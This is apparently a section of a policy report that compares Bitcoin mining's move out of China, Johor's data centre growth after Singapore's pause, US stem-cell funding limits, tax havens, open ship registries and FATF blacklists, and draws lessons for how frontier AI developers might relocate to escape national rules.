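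The fall in total hashrate is firmer evidence that many miners switched off, because it does not depend on anyone's reported location. If China still had its April share of 46% when the ban came, a 38% fall would mean that about a sixth of its mining never stopped. This is a rough guess, since China's share may have changed after April and miners elsewhere were adding machines.

Cambridge has since turned to surveys, which have a different weakness. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports that the surveys cover mining companies with a little more than half of the hashrate. So many American firms took part in the 2025 survey that it probably overstated the American share.

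#### Where the miners went

The United States gained the most. Its hashrate had already risen from 16 EH/s in January 2021 to 26 EH/s in June, before most Chinese miners could have arrived. It then reached 43 EH/s in August and 71 EH/s the following January. It added 28 EH/s in those five months, more than Kazakhstan had at its peak. Over half of American mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. The Cambridge researchers suggest that cheap electricity, available sites and favourable state laws drew miners there.

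Russia had plenty of energy and a long border with China, yet its estimated hashrate fell from 14 to 9 EH/s between August 2021 and January 2022. Its central bank was campaigning to outlaw mining, which may have deterred miners who had just left China because of its ban. Russia later recovered to second place, with 17% of the world's hashrate in mid-2026.

Kazakhstan is the clearest example of a haven that attracted more mining than it could power. Its share rose almost sixfold before the ban and then more than doubled by August 2021. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October. Power then ran short, and repeated outages late in the year forced miners to suspend work, as did a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022. The government raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners.

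At first the damage was modest. Kazakhstan's hashrate in January 2022 was only 9% below its peak, and its share fell mainly because other countries were still growing. But the government then rationed electricity and required miners to sell coins through a state-approved financial centre. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was down to about 15 EH/s, while the worldwide network was five times as large as in January 2022, so the country's share was back close to the 2019 figure.

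Kazakhstan is now trying to attract miners again. *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the country will let them generate their own electricity from surplus gas. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Kemelova, 2026) describes another scheme, in force since July, that offers large miners a total of 300 megawatts (MW) of electricity at capped prices in return for some of their coins. Each applicant must own a data centre of at least 150 MW at a single address, so the quota would supply only two such sites at full power. The government can monitor two large sites far more easily than hundreds of small ones.

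China never fully enforced its ban. In late 2025 miners were using cheap electricity and spare data centre capacity in energy-rich provinces. The data firm CryptoQuant put China's share at 15–20%, close to the 14.1% in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Philpot's mid-2026 estimate for China, 115 EH/s, is almost as much computing power as the whole global network had in August 2021, though modern machines need much less electricity for the same work.

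#### What mining can show about AI

Mining shows that a worldwide industry can lose its largest location and quickly resume its growth. AI training would probably move more slowly. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can ship them in small batches, start each batch on arrival and hide some in a shed. A frontier developer would have to find or build one large site before it could start training, and a government would be more likely to notice the site.

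A miner can also sell its coins anywhere in the world, so China could not threaten miners with the loss of their main market, whereas a home state can make that threat to an AI developer. Many miners can switch off when electricity is scarce and switch on again later, but Ethan Vera of Luxor, the company behind Hashrate Index, told Philpot that AI sites can't yet do this. Shortages like Kazakhstan's would therefore be even more expensive for AI sites.

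With Bitcoin at about half its October 2025 price, mining companies have been switching their power connections to AI use, and the publicly listed ones have announced contracts worth more than $70 billion. Some of the infrastructure that drew miners may therefore draw AI developers to the same places, whatever the local AI rules are.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore's data centre capacity grew from about 200 MW in 2015 to over 1,000 MW in 2020, according to Lim's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. By 2021 data centres used 7% of the electricity in a country that has little land and imports its fuel. The government suspended construction of new ones in 2019. Existing data centres stayed open, but operators needed somewhere else to expand.

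The pause ended in 2022, but Singapore still rationed new capacity. Mallesons' *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)* says four applicants shared 80 MW in 2023. A second round opened in December 2025, offering at least 200 MW. Applicants had to get half their power from approved green sources and use no more than 1.25 units of electricity in total for each unit that reached their computers. Singapore provisionally awarded 200 MW, well short of what applicants wanted, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

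#### How Johor grew

Most of the growth went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. In 2021 Keppel, a company linked to Singapore's government, built a 10 MW data centre there. The research firm DC Byte puts Johor's entire operating capacity that year at 10 MW. Capacity had risen to more than 900 MW by the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year on average. In the first half of 2026 it reached 1,110 MW, with another 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned.

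Johor may have overtaken Singapore in data centre capacity, depending on the estimate. The rating agency Moody's puts Singapore at about 1,000 MW, according to Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*. But Mallesons says that an extra 200 MW would increase Singapore's capacity by 10–15%, which implies a total of 1,300 to 2,000 MW.

Companies arrived in an order that fits the idea that early success attracts investment. Paul Mah, a technology commentator, told Lim that other operators quickly copied Keppel, including the Chinese company GDS, whose business there is now called DayOne. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was an early customer. Microsoft and Oracle came later, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) also names Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba as investors. Keppel's state links made it an especially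 convincing first investor, because other firms could assume that Singapore would tolerate the move.

Singapore encouraged the activity to move next door. The government signed economic partnerships covering Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, and promoted both as complements to Singapore. Operators in Johor therefore had no reason to fear that Singapore would punish them, as they might have if it had wanted to stop the activity altogether.

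#### The pause or the price

AsiaOne describes Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's pause and puts the benefit at US$35 billion. But Johor was also much cheaper. Electricity there costs about 13 to 17 Singapore cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 30 in Singapore. A data centre drawing a constant 50 MW would save S$58 million to S$78 million a year on electricity in Johor. Lim cites land prices of about S$5 a square foot in a Johor technology park and S$6,000 in Singapore. The two sites may not be comparable, but land in Johor is undoubtedly far cheaper.

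Timing helps separate the two causes. Land and power were presumably cheaper in Johor before 2019 too, yet operators built some 800 MW in Singapore between 2015 and 2020 and hardly anything in Johor. Lower costs alone evidently didn't draw them across the strait. They wanted to be close to Singapore's customers and undersea cables, and Singapore was the obvious choice until it stopped accepting new projects.

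The pause probably determined when the growth left Singapore, but it cannot explain why the growth went to Johor. Batam is also close to Singapore, and the Singapore government promoted it at the same time, but it attracted far less. Johor's terms were part of the reason. An operator that had bought land in both places told Lim that it built in Johor first because approvals were quicker there. Johor's operators also received full exemptions from some taxes, and in 2023 the state electricity company launched a scheme to connect data centres faster.

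Two other changes make the pause's effect look larger than it was. Demand for AI computing surged after 2022, and most of Johor's capacity dates from those years. Chinese technology companies had been looking for sites in Southeast Asia since the trade war with the United States began in 2018. Some would probably have built in Johor even without Singapore's pause, although nobody has estimated how many.

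#### Strain and stricter approvals

Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre uses as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. Data centres used 4% of the country's electricity in 2025. If all the projects with supply agreements reached full size, they would need over 7,000 MW, about a quarter of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity.

Some of that demand may never appear. Operators in Johor had requested more than 1,200 MW by June 2025 but were using a little over 600 MW. A developer has good reason to request more power than it needs, since spare capacity lets it grow later and keeps the power from competitors. The electricity company may then build plants and lines that nobody uses. Since early 2026, operators have had to use at least 85% of the power they declared for their first four years or pay a penalty.

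In February 2026 about 50 people protested outside a construction site in southern Johor, complaining about dust and the site's demand for water in a state where the supply often fails. It was the first protest of its kind in Malaysia. Weeks later the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country had stopped new applications for data centres unrelated to AI.

Johor began tightening its own approvals in 2024. Late in 2025 it banned the two most water-intensive types of data centre, and it increasingly expects new projects to use renewable energy. By November 2026 it had approved 21 million litres of treated water a day, about 1% of the state's production, for 19 data centres that had asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). A minister in the national government still complained that some states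 sometimes approved projects without considering whether there was enough water, as Alhadjri (2026) reported in *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*.

The stricter rules have not yet driven the industry away. Only 0.7% of the space that operators rent out in Johor was vacant in the first half of 2026, and the rating agency Fitch expected much of Singapore's unmet demand to go there, though an analyst at the property firm Savills saw more interest in Thailand. This roughly fits Baldwin and Krugman's argument about agglomeration, that an established location can impose costs that would have deterred its first investors. Strong demand for computing would also have helped.

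#### What Johor can show about AI

Johor is physically the closest of the three cases to AI, although most of the capacity customers have committed to there is for storage and social media. It shows that a new location can go from almost no data-centre capacity to a gigawatt in about five years when a wealthy neighbour stops building. A frontier developer escaping a ban could move faster by renting existing data centres, but it would need an owner with enough suitable chips and a government willing to risk displeasing other states.

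Distance would matter less for training than for serving customers. Lim reports that customers can experience delays if a data centre is more than 50 to 100 kilometres away. A training run has no customers waiting, so a ban on training in Singapore could send work to Patagonia as easily as to Johor. Johor's closeness to Singapore would be less of an advantage, and places with abundant power would have a better chance of attracting the work.

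The case provides little evidence about companies escaping AI safety rules. Microsoft did not go to Johor to train a model that Singapore prohibited, and Singapore still bought the services. Johor's dependence on a few customers could also become a problem. DayOne and another operator, Bridge, own at least 58% of the capacity now running in Johor, and ByteDance is the largest customer of the state's Chinese operators. If ByteDance left, investors might lose confidence much faster than one would expect from the number of buildings.

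### American limits on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The work was controversial because it destroyed embryos. Federal law already barred public funding for such research, and Thomson had paid for his with money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

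In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not for work on new ones. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) stress in *Growing Stem Cells* that this was not a ban. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for any research that state law allowed. The policy also opened the first clear route to federal grants in the field. For scientists, its weakness was that mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them poor material for treatments. A laboratory that also wanted to use newer lines had to keep that work physically separate.

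#### How the study measured the effect

America's share of world research was falling anyway as other countries invested more, so Furman and colleagues couldn't just count American papers before and after 2001. They needed to compare against a field the policy had not affected, and chose RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998 and was just as exciting to biologists. Few laboratories could easily move between the two fields.

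The study took a set of founding papers in each field, 16 on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. It counted later papers that cited them, as a measure of research building on those discoveries, and separated American papers from foreign ones. The method assumes that, without the policy, the balance between American and foreign work would have changed in the same way in both fields.

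Suppose, with invented numbers, that before 2001 Americans and foreigners each published 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. Afterwards, foreigners publish 200 a year in each field, while Americans publish 180 on RNA interference and 108 on stem cells. The American total is 90% of the foreign one in RNA interference, the unaffected field, and 54% in stem cells. Since 54 is 60% of 90, American stem-cell research is 40% below the level expected from the RNA interference comparison.

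The actual shortfall was about the same. Furman and colleagues put it at 35–40% overall, but American output was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

#### Who recovered

Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. State governments also promised funding, but little of it had reached laboratories when the recovery began.

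Other Americans worked with foreign colleagues. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not in later years, while the number by Americans alone fell much more. An American scientist could apparently keep a job and laboratory in the United States while a partner in a more permissive country did the work that federal grants would not cover.

Some of the estimate probably reflects causes other than the policy. American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August and a project usually takes at least six months to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute this early shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications. When they used other stem-cell research as the comparison, they found a clear shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They consider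 that comparison less reliable because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could switch to animal or adult ones, which would have affected the comparison group too.

#### What Britain and Singapore gained

Britain and Singapore both allowed the research and hoped to profit from American restraint. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries generally increased their support for the field, though they still spent much less than the United States spent under its limits. Researchers in Singapore began to contribute significantly after 2001. The National University of Singapore and the University of Sheffield both produced a notable number of papers.

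It is hard to say how much American policy contributed to the stem-cell research gains of countries such as Singapore and Britain. Singapore already had a leading stem-cell scientist before 2001, and British researchers were among the main foreign contributors. Furman and colleagues say they cannot measure the gains of individual countries, because none had a sudden policy change that would allow a comparison like the American one. Research outside the United States was spread over many countries, so no single haven emerged.

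The lost American work may never have moved abroad, and the world may have had less stem-cell research for a few years. If foreign laboratories had taken over the work, foreign research on stem cells should have grown faster than foreign research on RNA interference. The study's estimates show no clear sign of that, though a study with only 16 founding papers could easily miss a moderate shift.

#### What stem cells can show about AI

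The closest equivalent in AI would be a government refusing to fund certain research or lend its supercomputers for it. That would hurt university researchers but hardly affect frontier developers, who raise their money privately. The case is therefore weak evidence of how these developers would respond to a ban.

Researchers facing a restriction look for other money at home and for partners abroad before they consider emigrating. Under an AI ban, an American laboratory might similarly fund a foreign partner to run the forbidden training while its own staff worked on the parts that remained legal. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to regulate foreign collaboration and investment as well as domestic training.

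### Whether early success brought more investment

| | Bitcoin mining | Data centres | Stem-cell research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Ban | Pause, then rationing | Limits on federal funding |
| Growth elsewhere | World total recovered in six months | Johor passed 900 MW in about four years | No clear shift abroad |
| More investment after early success | In the United States; briefly in Kazakhstan | Yes, in Johor | No clear evidence |
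| How long it lasted | United States still first in 2026; Kazakhstan's share collapsed | Still growing in 2026 | American output recovered by 2007 |

Johor offers the best evidence that one success can lead to others. The first data centre was small, other operators quickly copied it, and the largest American firms came once Johor had a track record. But the later investors could also see full buildings and a long queue of customers, so they did not have to rely on what earlier investors had chosen. Batam has recently begun to attract more projects too, partly because operators want to spread their risks, which shows that companies do not care only about being near one another.

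In Kazakhstan, growth soon destroyed the conditions that had attracted miners. They could install machines within weeks, but a new power station takes years, so crowding became a problem long before the country could add enough power. In the tipping-point model, crowding slows a haven's growth until it settles at a stable size. Kazakhstan's adjustment was less smooth because the government had to cut off miners who had already arrived. An AI haven with limited power could have the same problem, although it would have more warning because large data centres take longer to build.

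The United States did better with the same kind of miners because it had far more electricity and many states where they could look for it. It had hardly set itself up as a haven to undercut China. Philpot finds a similar pattern in the newer mining countries. Paraguay and Ethiopia, which have cheap hydroelectric power, kept most of their mining when the price of Bitcoin fell, while places that had relied on temporary subsidies tended to lose theirs.

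These cases probably make relocation look more common than it is. Kazakhstan and Johor are famous because an industry arrived there suddenly. Cases where nothing moved after a restriction attract less attention, and the stem-cell case would look much more like a success for foreign havens if nobody had compared it with another field.

Host governments also tightened their rules sooner than people who worry about havens usually expect. Kazakhstan did so within months of its boom, and Johor within about three years of its first large project. Ethiopia stopped issuing new mining permits in 2025, and Norway turned against new mining sites the same year. In Kazakhstan and Johor, the pressure came from shortages or nuisances that local people felt. Weak AI safety rules might not provoke the same reaction, since most of the harm from misused models would probably occur elsewhere.

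## How tax havens and shipping registries grew and were constrained

Using a tax haven or a foreign shipping registry mostly takes paperwork, whereas Bitcoin miners and data centre operators had to move machines to escape a restriction. Tax havens and foreign registries have existed for decades, and governments have tried several ways of constraining them, with mixed results.

### Profit that moves on paper

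Profit shifting is when a multinational company moves profit from a high-tax country to a low-tax one to save tax. Suppose a software company makes $100 million of profit in a country with a 25% tax rate, so it owes $25 million. It sells the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% rate, then pays the subsidiary $80 million a year to use them. The company now reports $20 million of profit at home and pays $5 million of tax, while the subsidiary reports $80 million and pays $4 million. The total tax bill has fallen from $25 million to $9 million, although the company's programmers, offices and customers have not moved.

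A company can get the same result by borrowing from the haven subsidiary and paying it interest, or by adjusting the prices its subsidiaries charge each other. Most countries require these prices to match what unrelated firms would charge. Tax inspectors find this hard to check for a unique asset, such as a program's source code, because no unrelated firm has ever bought it.

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman) estimates that companies shifted $1,038 billion to havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profit companies booked outside their home countries, compared with 4% in 1975 and 36% in 2015. Governments lost the equivalent of 7.6% of the corporate tax they collected. The Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland’s GDP to Trump’s tax conquest* attributes $82 billion of tax losses a year to American multinationals, or 29% of the total, which implies a worldwide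 loss of about $280 billion.

Gidron and colleagues get their figure by comparing foreign-owned firms with local ones in each haven. In Ireland in 2015, local firms made about 50 cents of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while foreign-owned firms made about $8. By 2023 foreign-owned firms were making $6.67. The economists treat the excess over local firms as profit shifted from other countries. Some foreign-owned firms may really be more profitable, but earlier work by two of the same economists found that differences in capital, industry and research spending could not explain the gap.

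Studies of individual companies' accounts point to much less profit shifting. They typically find that reported profit falls by a little over 1% when a country raises its tax rate by one percentage point, while country-level studies find a fall of 2.5% to 5.2%. Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri, in *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, attribute the gap to companies that shift all their profit and so report none. Using British tax returns, they found a fall of 2.4% with those companies included and 1.3% without them. A method that missed such companies might put the 2023 total nearer $500 billion, but the higher figure is probably more accurate.

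Companies move much less real activity than profit to tax havens. In Puerto Rico, foreign-owned firms reported $14.75 of profit for each dollar of wages in 2023. Bilicka and colleagues also estimate that a one-percentage-point tax rise reduces investment by 0.8% among multinationals that shift profit aggressively and by 1.8% among those that don't shift profit. A company that can shift its profit abroad on paper has less reason to move its factories there. Ireland, however, attracted American factories as well as profit.

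### How the Cayman Islands became a haven

Barclays opened the first bank in the Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, in 1953. The islands had no telephone system, and the bank stood on the capital's only paved road. Customers might meet cattle on the way there. According to Dainoff, in *Outlaw Heaven*, the islands had never had significant taxes, and the government raised its money from import duties, postage stamps and fees from banks and companies.

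In 1966 newly arrived bankers helped persuade the legislature to pass laws on banks, trusts and currency exchange. Among them was Jean Doucet, who opened one of the first private banks on the islands that year. The bankers suggested most of the laws' contents in committee meetings that the islands' financial secretary chaired. A trade association of finance professionals had to approve any financial bill before the legislature voted on it.

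The Cayman Islands were also lucky that their rivals became less attractive to investors. The Bahamas had been the region's main offshore centre, but in 1967 voters there elected Lynden Pindling, who had campaigned against gambling and corruption and wanted to end white minority rule. Bankers and lawyers began to look elsewhere. Jamaica was richer than the Caymans and had similar law, but it had been independent since 1962 and seemed determined to run its own economy. The Caymans had chosen to stay British, which gave investors familiar courts, but they could still set their own taxes. Their new banking and trust laws were already in force when money started leaving the Bahamas.

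By 1967 the Cayman Islands had international telephone lines and an airport that could take jets. By the early 1970s every major American bank had a branch there. The government became open about its aims and in 1970 set up a Tax Haven Committee to promote the business. When American investigators pressed for information about bank customers, the legislature passed a law in 1976 that made it a crime to disclose such information, or even to ask for it. The industry had helped write the rules long before 1997, when the islands created a single financial regulator, the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority.

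Britain could have overruled the islands, but it had a financial reason to let the haven grow. Some officials had welcomed the business because a territory with its own income would no longer need British aid. The Bank of England, however, worried in 1969 that foreign promoters were trying to turn small islands into their own "private empires".

The Caymans grew much as the earlier account of early success would predict. A few banks came first, then lawyers and accountants, and the government increasingly depended on them. The industry was also unusually easy to start, because the islands sold the use of their laws and needed little else except telephones and a runway. Its growth therefore didn't run into the kind of shortage that hit Kazakhstan's miners. Pieretti, Thisse and Zanaj (2011) add in *Tax havens or safe havens* that small states can rewrite their laws quickly because they have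 fewer competing interest groups to satisfy.

### The global minimum tax

For years, governments mainly tried to limit profit shifting by checking more strictly the prices that a company's subsidiaries charge each other. From 2015, the OECD organised a large international effort to do this. It made more work for tax advisers, but companies still sent about a third of their foreign profits to havens. The global minimum tax, which countries began to apply in 2024, lets another country collect the difference when a haven taxes profits below the minimum rate.

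The global minimum tax covers corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% tax on its profit in some country, the parent company's home state can charge it the difference, known as a top-up. If the home state doesn't, other states where the group operates can. The low-tax country can also charge the top-up itself before any other state does.

In the software example, the haven subsidiary pays 5% on $80 million, so the top-up is 10%, or $8 million. The company's total tax bill rises from $9 million to $17 million. That is still $8 million less than it would pay by reporting everything at home, but Bilicka and colleagues estimate that setting up and running the arrangement costs about 4.5% of a company's true taxable profit, or $4.5 million here. The net saving therefore falls from $11.5 million to $3.5 million, and some companies would decide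 the arrangement was no longer worthwhile.

The haven's best response is to raise its own tax rate to 15%. At 5%, it collects $4 million of the $12 million the company owes, and the home state collects the other $8 million. At 15%, the haven collects all $12 million, and the company pays no more in total. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax. Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the tax. When a haven raises its rate this way, the home state gains only if companies stop shifting profit there.

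The actual rules are more complicated than this, partly because they exempt some profit in proportion to a group's wages and physical assets in the country. A data centre is mostly physical assets, so its owner would keep more of a host's tax cut than a subsidiary that held only patents.

Thomas reported for Reuters that more than 60 countries and territories had adopted the tax by July 2026. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD paper, compared companies just above and just below the €750 million threshold, before and after the tax began. The companies above it paid higher tax rates, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment in 2024. The OECD estimated that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. It had earlier projected $155 billion to $192 billion a year once the tax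 was fully working.

An OECD (2026) forecast, based on modelling, suggests that the tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6%. The first-year results are limited because they come from companies near the threshold, which are the smallest ones the tax covers, and a giant technology company might react differently. One year is also too short to show some responses, since few firms would close a factory that soon after a tax rise.

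#### The American exemption

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, arguing that it gave other countries power over American income. His administration threatened to retaliate against countries that charged American companies top-up taxes, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. In January 2026 the OECD and its negotiating partners settled the dispute with a "side-by-side" arrangement, which recognises America's own minimum tax. According to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026), groups with an American parent are exempt from both the home-state rule and the rule that lets other states charge the top-up when the home state does not, for fiscal years starting in 2026 or later.

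They still owe any top-up that a host country charges on profits earned there, as Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026) notes. Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026) reports that Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard were among the companies that paid top-ups for 2025, and that the exemption does not refund those payments.

The exemption changes what a haven can gain by keeping its taxes low. If the haven drops its own top-up tax, a German group saves nothing because Germany collects the difference, but an American group keeps the saving, apart from whatever the United States takes under its own rules. Havens could therefore start competing for American companies again. The Tax Justice Network attributes 29% of tax losses to these companies, and Gidron and colleagues attribute about half of shifted profit to them.

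Opinions differ on how much of the global minimum tax is left. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, written by Milin and Georges for a coalition that campaigns for financial transparency, prefers the deal to abandoning the tax. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* counts only about 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions as having started to implement the tax, and argues that profit shifting was declining before the tax existed.

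That decline came entirely from American companies. In 2018 they booked more than half of their foreign profits in havens, and by 2023 the share was 41%. For companies from other countries, it rose from 27% to 31%. The American share began to fall just after the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. Gidron and colleagues call this analysis provisional, but the timing suggests that a large country can restrain its own companies without waiting for others to act.

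### Ship registries and port inspection

An open registry accepts ships with few restrictions on the nationality of the owner or crew. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the three largest on 1 January 2026 were Liberia, whose ships could carry 447 million tons, Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million), which together had about 45% of the world fleet's capacity. Greek owners control more capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

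Shipowners chose these registries for low taxes, cheaper crews and lighter rules, and a registry that tightened its rules would risk losing their fees. Some registries are private businesses. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) names International Registries, a company, as the owner of the Marshall Islands registry.

Other states can enforce standards on ships from a lax registry because ships have to visit ports. A ship in Rotterdam is on Dutch territory, whatever its flag, so Dutch inspectors can board it and detain it, which stops it from earning money, until the owner fixes any serious defects. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) and publish a ranking of flags every year.

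The Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* uses three years of results for each flag with at least 30 inspections. The system treats a detention rate of 7% as normal and allows for luck. If inspectors have boarded a flag's ships N times, the flag gets on the White List only if it has fewer detentions than

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

According to the current Paris MoU list (2026), inspectors detained Panama's ships 338 times in 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025. Panama is on the White List because the limit for that many inspections is 369 detentions. South Korea had a lower detention rate, 4.1% compared with Panama's 5.9%, but is on the Grey List because its ships had 9 detentions in only 219 inspections, for which the limit is 8.6.

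Inspectors board ships from poorly ranked flags more often, and can eventually ban a ship they repeatedly detain. Charterers, banks and insurers also consider the ranking. A careful owner with a poorly ranked flag is therefore penalized for other owners' failings, and can move to a better flag by filing papers. Lax registries once benefited from this ease of switching, but it now gives them a reason to expel bad ships.

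Panama, the best recent example, fell to the Paris MoU Grey List in 2023 (Kaikoumu 2024). Its registry then screened new ships more strictly, removed ships linked to sanctions evasion and introduced age limits. Lloyd's List reported that the fleet shrank by 1.9% as a result. Panama returned to the White List in July 2026. In *Panama Returns to the Paris MoU White List Through Stronger Maritime Governance* (2026), the Panama Ship Registry celebrated this as the result of a sustained strategy. The ranking was probably not the only pressure, since an American regulator had praised Panama for expelling tankers that carried Iranian oil.

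The other large open registries also do well now. In a scorecard from the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, the five largest each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The Cayman Islands, whose small registry is popular with yacht owners, ranks first on the White List. Newer ships and new treaties would have raised standards somewhat even without inspections, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from inspections.

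None of this closed the open registries, and shipowners who use them still enjoy low taxes and a free choice of crew. But the registries had to raise their safety standards to keep attracting business. Pieretti and colleagues reach a similar result in their model of competing banking centres. When money moves easily and a small country is good at building institutions, the country does best in the model by offering investors better protection than its larger rival and charging them more for it.

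A state with busy ports can evidently also use inspections to punish a registry for reasons unrelated to safety. In January 2026 Panama's supreme court cancelled a Hong Kong company's contract to run two ports on the canal. Chinese authorities soon began inspecting and detaining far more Panamanian ships, and the registry lost about 5% of its tonnage as owners left to avoid the uncertainty.

### Tankers under false flags

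Inspectors can check only the ships that enter their ports. A tanker carrying sanctioned Russian or Iranian oil to a willing buyer may never dock at Rotterdam, so its owner gains little from a well-ranked flag. At first, many such ships moved to small registries that could not check them properly. Partly for this reason, the Cook Islands registry grew by about 140% in 2024. It has since removed dozens of tankers.

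Some shipowners now operate without a real flag, either by broadcasting the identity of a country that never registered the ship or by buying papers from a fraudulent registry. The maritime data firm Windward counted 290 tankers under fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, 88% of them linked to Western sanctions, and identified 20 fraudulent registries, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

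The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, found 529 ships falsely flying a country's flag in the year to April 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* reports that nearly 40 states had found their flags in use without their consent. The agency has approved guidelines for registries to check ships more carefully, but these can do little about an owner who never applies to a registry.

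Those 529 ships are less than 0.5% of the world's about 116,000 merchant vessels. That gap is small for safety at sea in general but large for enforcing sanctions, because the ships that escape inspection are the ones the sanctions are meant to stop.

### Blacklists of weak states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, puts pressure on a whole state through its banks, much as port inspections put pressure on a registry through its ships. It publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak rules. FATF members expect their own banks to take extra care with customers and payments from the worst of these jurisdictions, and many banks are wary of the others too. Foreign banks may delay a listed country's payments or close its accounts.

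The FATF's first list, in June 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands, which passed new laws and came off the list a year later. The Cayman Islands were on a milder "grey list" from 2021 to 2023 and again made changes to get off it.

There is fairly good evidence that listing leads states to change their laws. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Fight Terrorist Financing* (2019) that states on the FATF's list criminalized terrorist financing sooner than other states. The threat to their economies appears to be real. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that after a country was put on the grey list, the money flowing into it fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries are often listed when they have other problems, which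 may have caused some of that fall.

It is less clear whether behaviour changes as much as the law. Dainoff observes that every tax haven complied in some form with the international campaigns that began around 2000, and that very few went out of business. Pieretti and colleagues report that the political scientist Jason Sharman tested whether the bans on anonymity worked by asking 54 firms in 22 countries for offers of financial services. He concluded that large rich economies such as the United States and Britain were more to blame for financial secrecy than tropical islands. The islands had more to fear from a blacklist because big states can keep themselves and their friends off it.

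### How AI differs

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack use the bodies that regulate shipping and combat money laundering as models for certifying states' AI rules. How well those bodies' methods would work for AI depends on several differences between the industries.

| | Tax havens | Open ship registries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Profit, on paper | A ship's registration | Computers and some people, if the rule covers training |
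| Who other states must reach | The parent company or its subsidiaries | The shipowner | The developer, its chip suppliers or its customers |
| Where they can inspect | Company accounts | Ports | Data centres, if the host agrees; models, when they go on sale |
| What one failure costs | Some tax revenue | A wreck or an oil spill | Possibly harm worldwide |

An AI developer could escape some rules through paperwork alone, perhaps by registering an AI-run company in Argentina if the law there allowed it. A domestic ban on training would be harder to escape, because the developer would need a data centre in another country. An AI haven would therefore be harder to start than a tax haven like the Cayman Islands. It would also be harder to undo, because a company can bring its profits home in next year's accounts if the tax rules change, but a finished data centre stays where it is.

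To constrain an AI haven, other states would have to reach fewer firms than the minimum tax covers. The tax applies to every group with more than €750 million of revenue, while only a small number of companies can train a frontier model. But those companies are mostly in the United States and China. The minimum tax survived an American exemption that weakened it somewhat, but an agreement on AI would miss a large part of the industry if either country refused to join.

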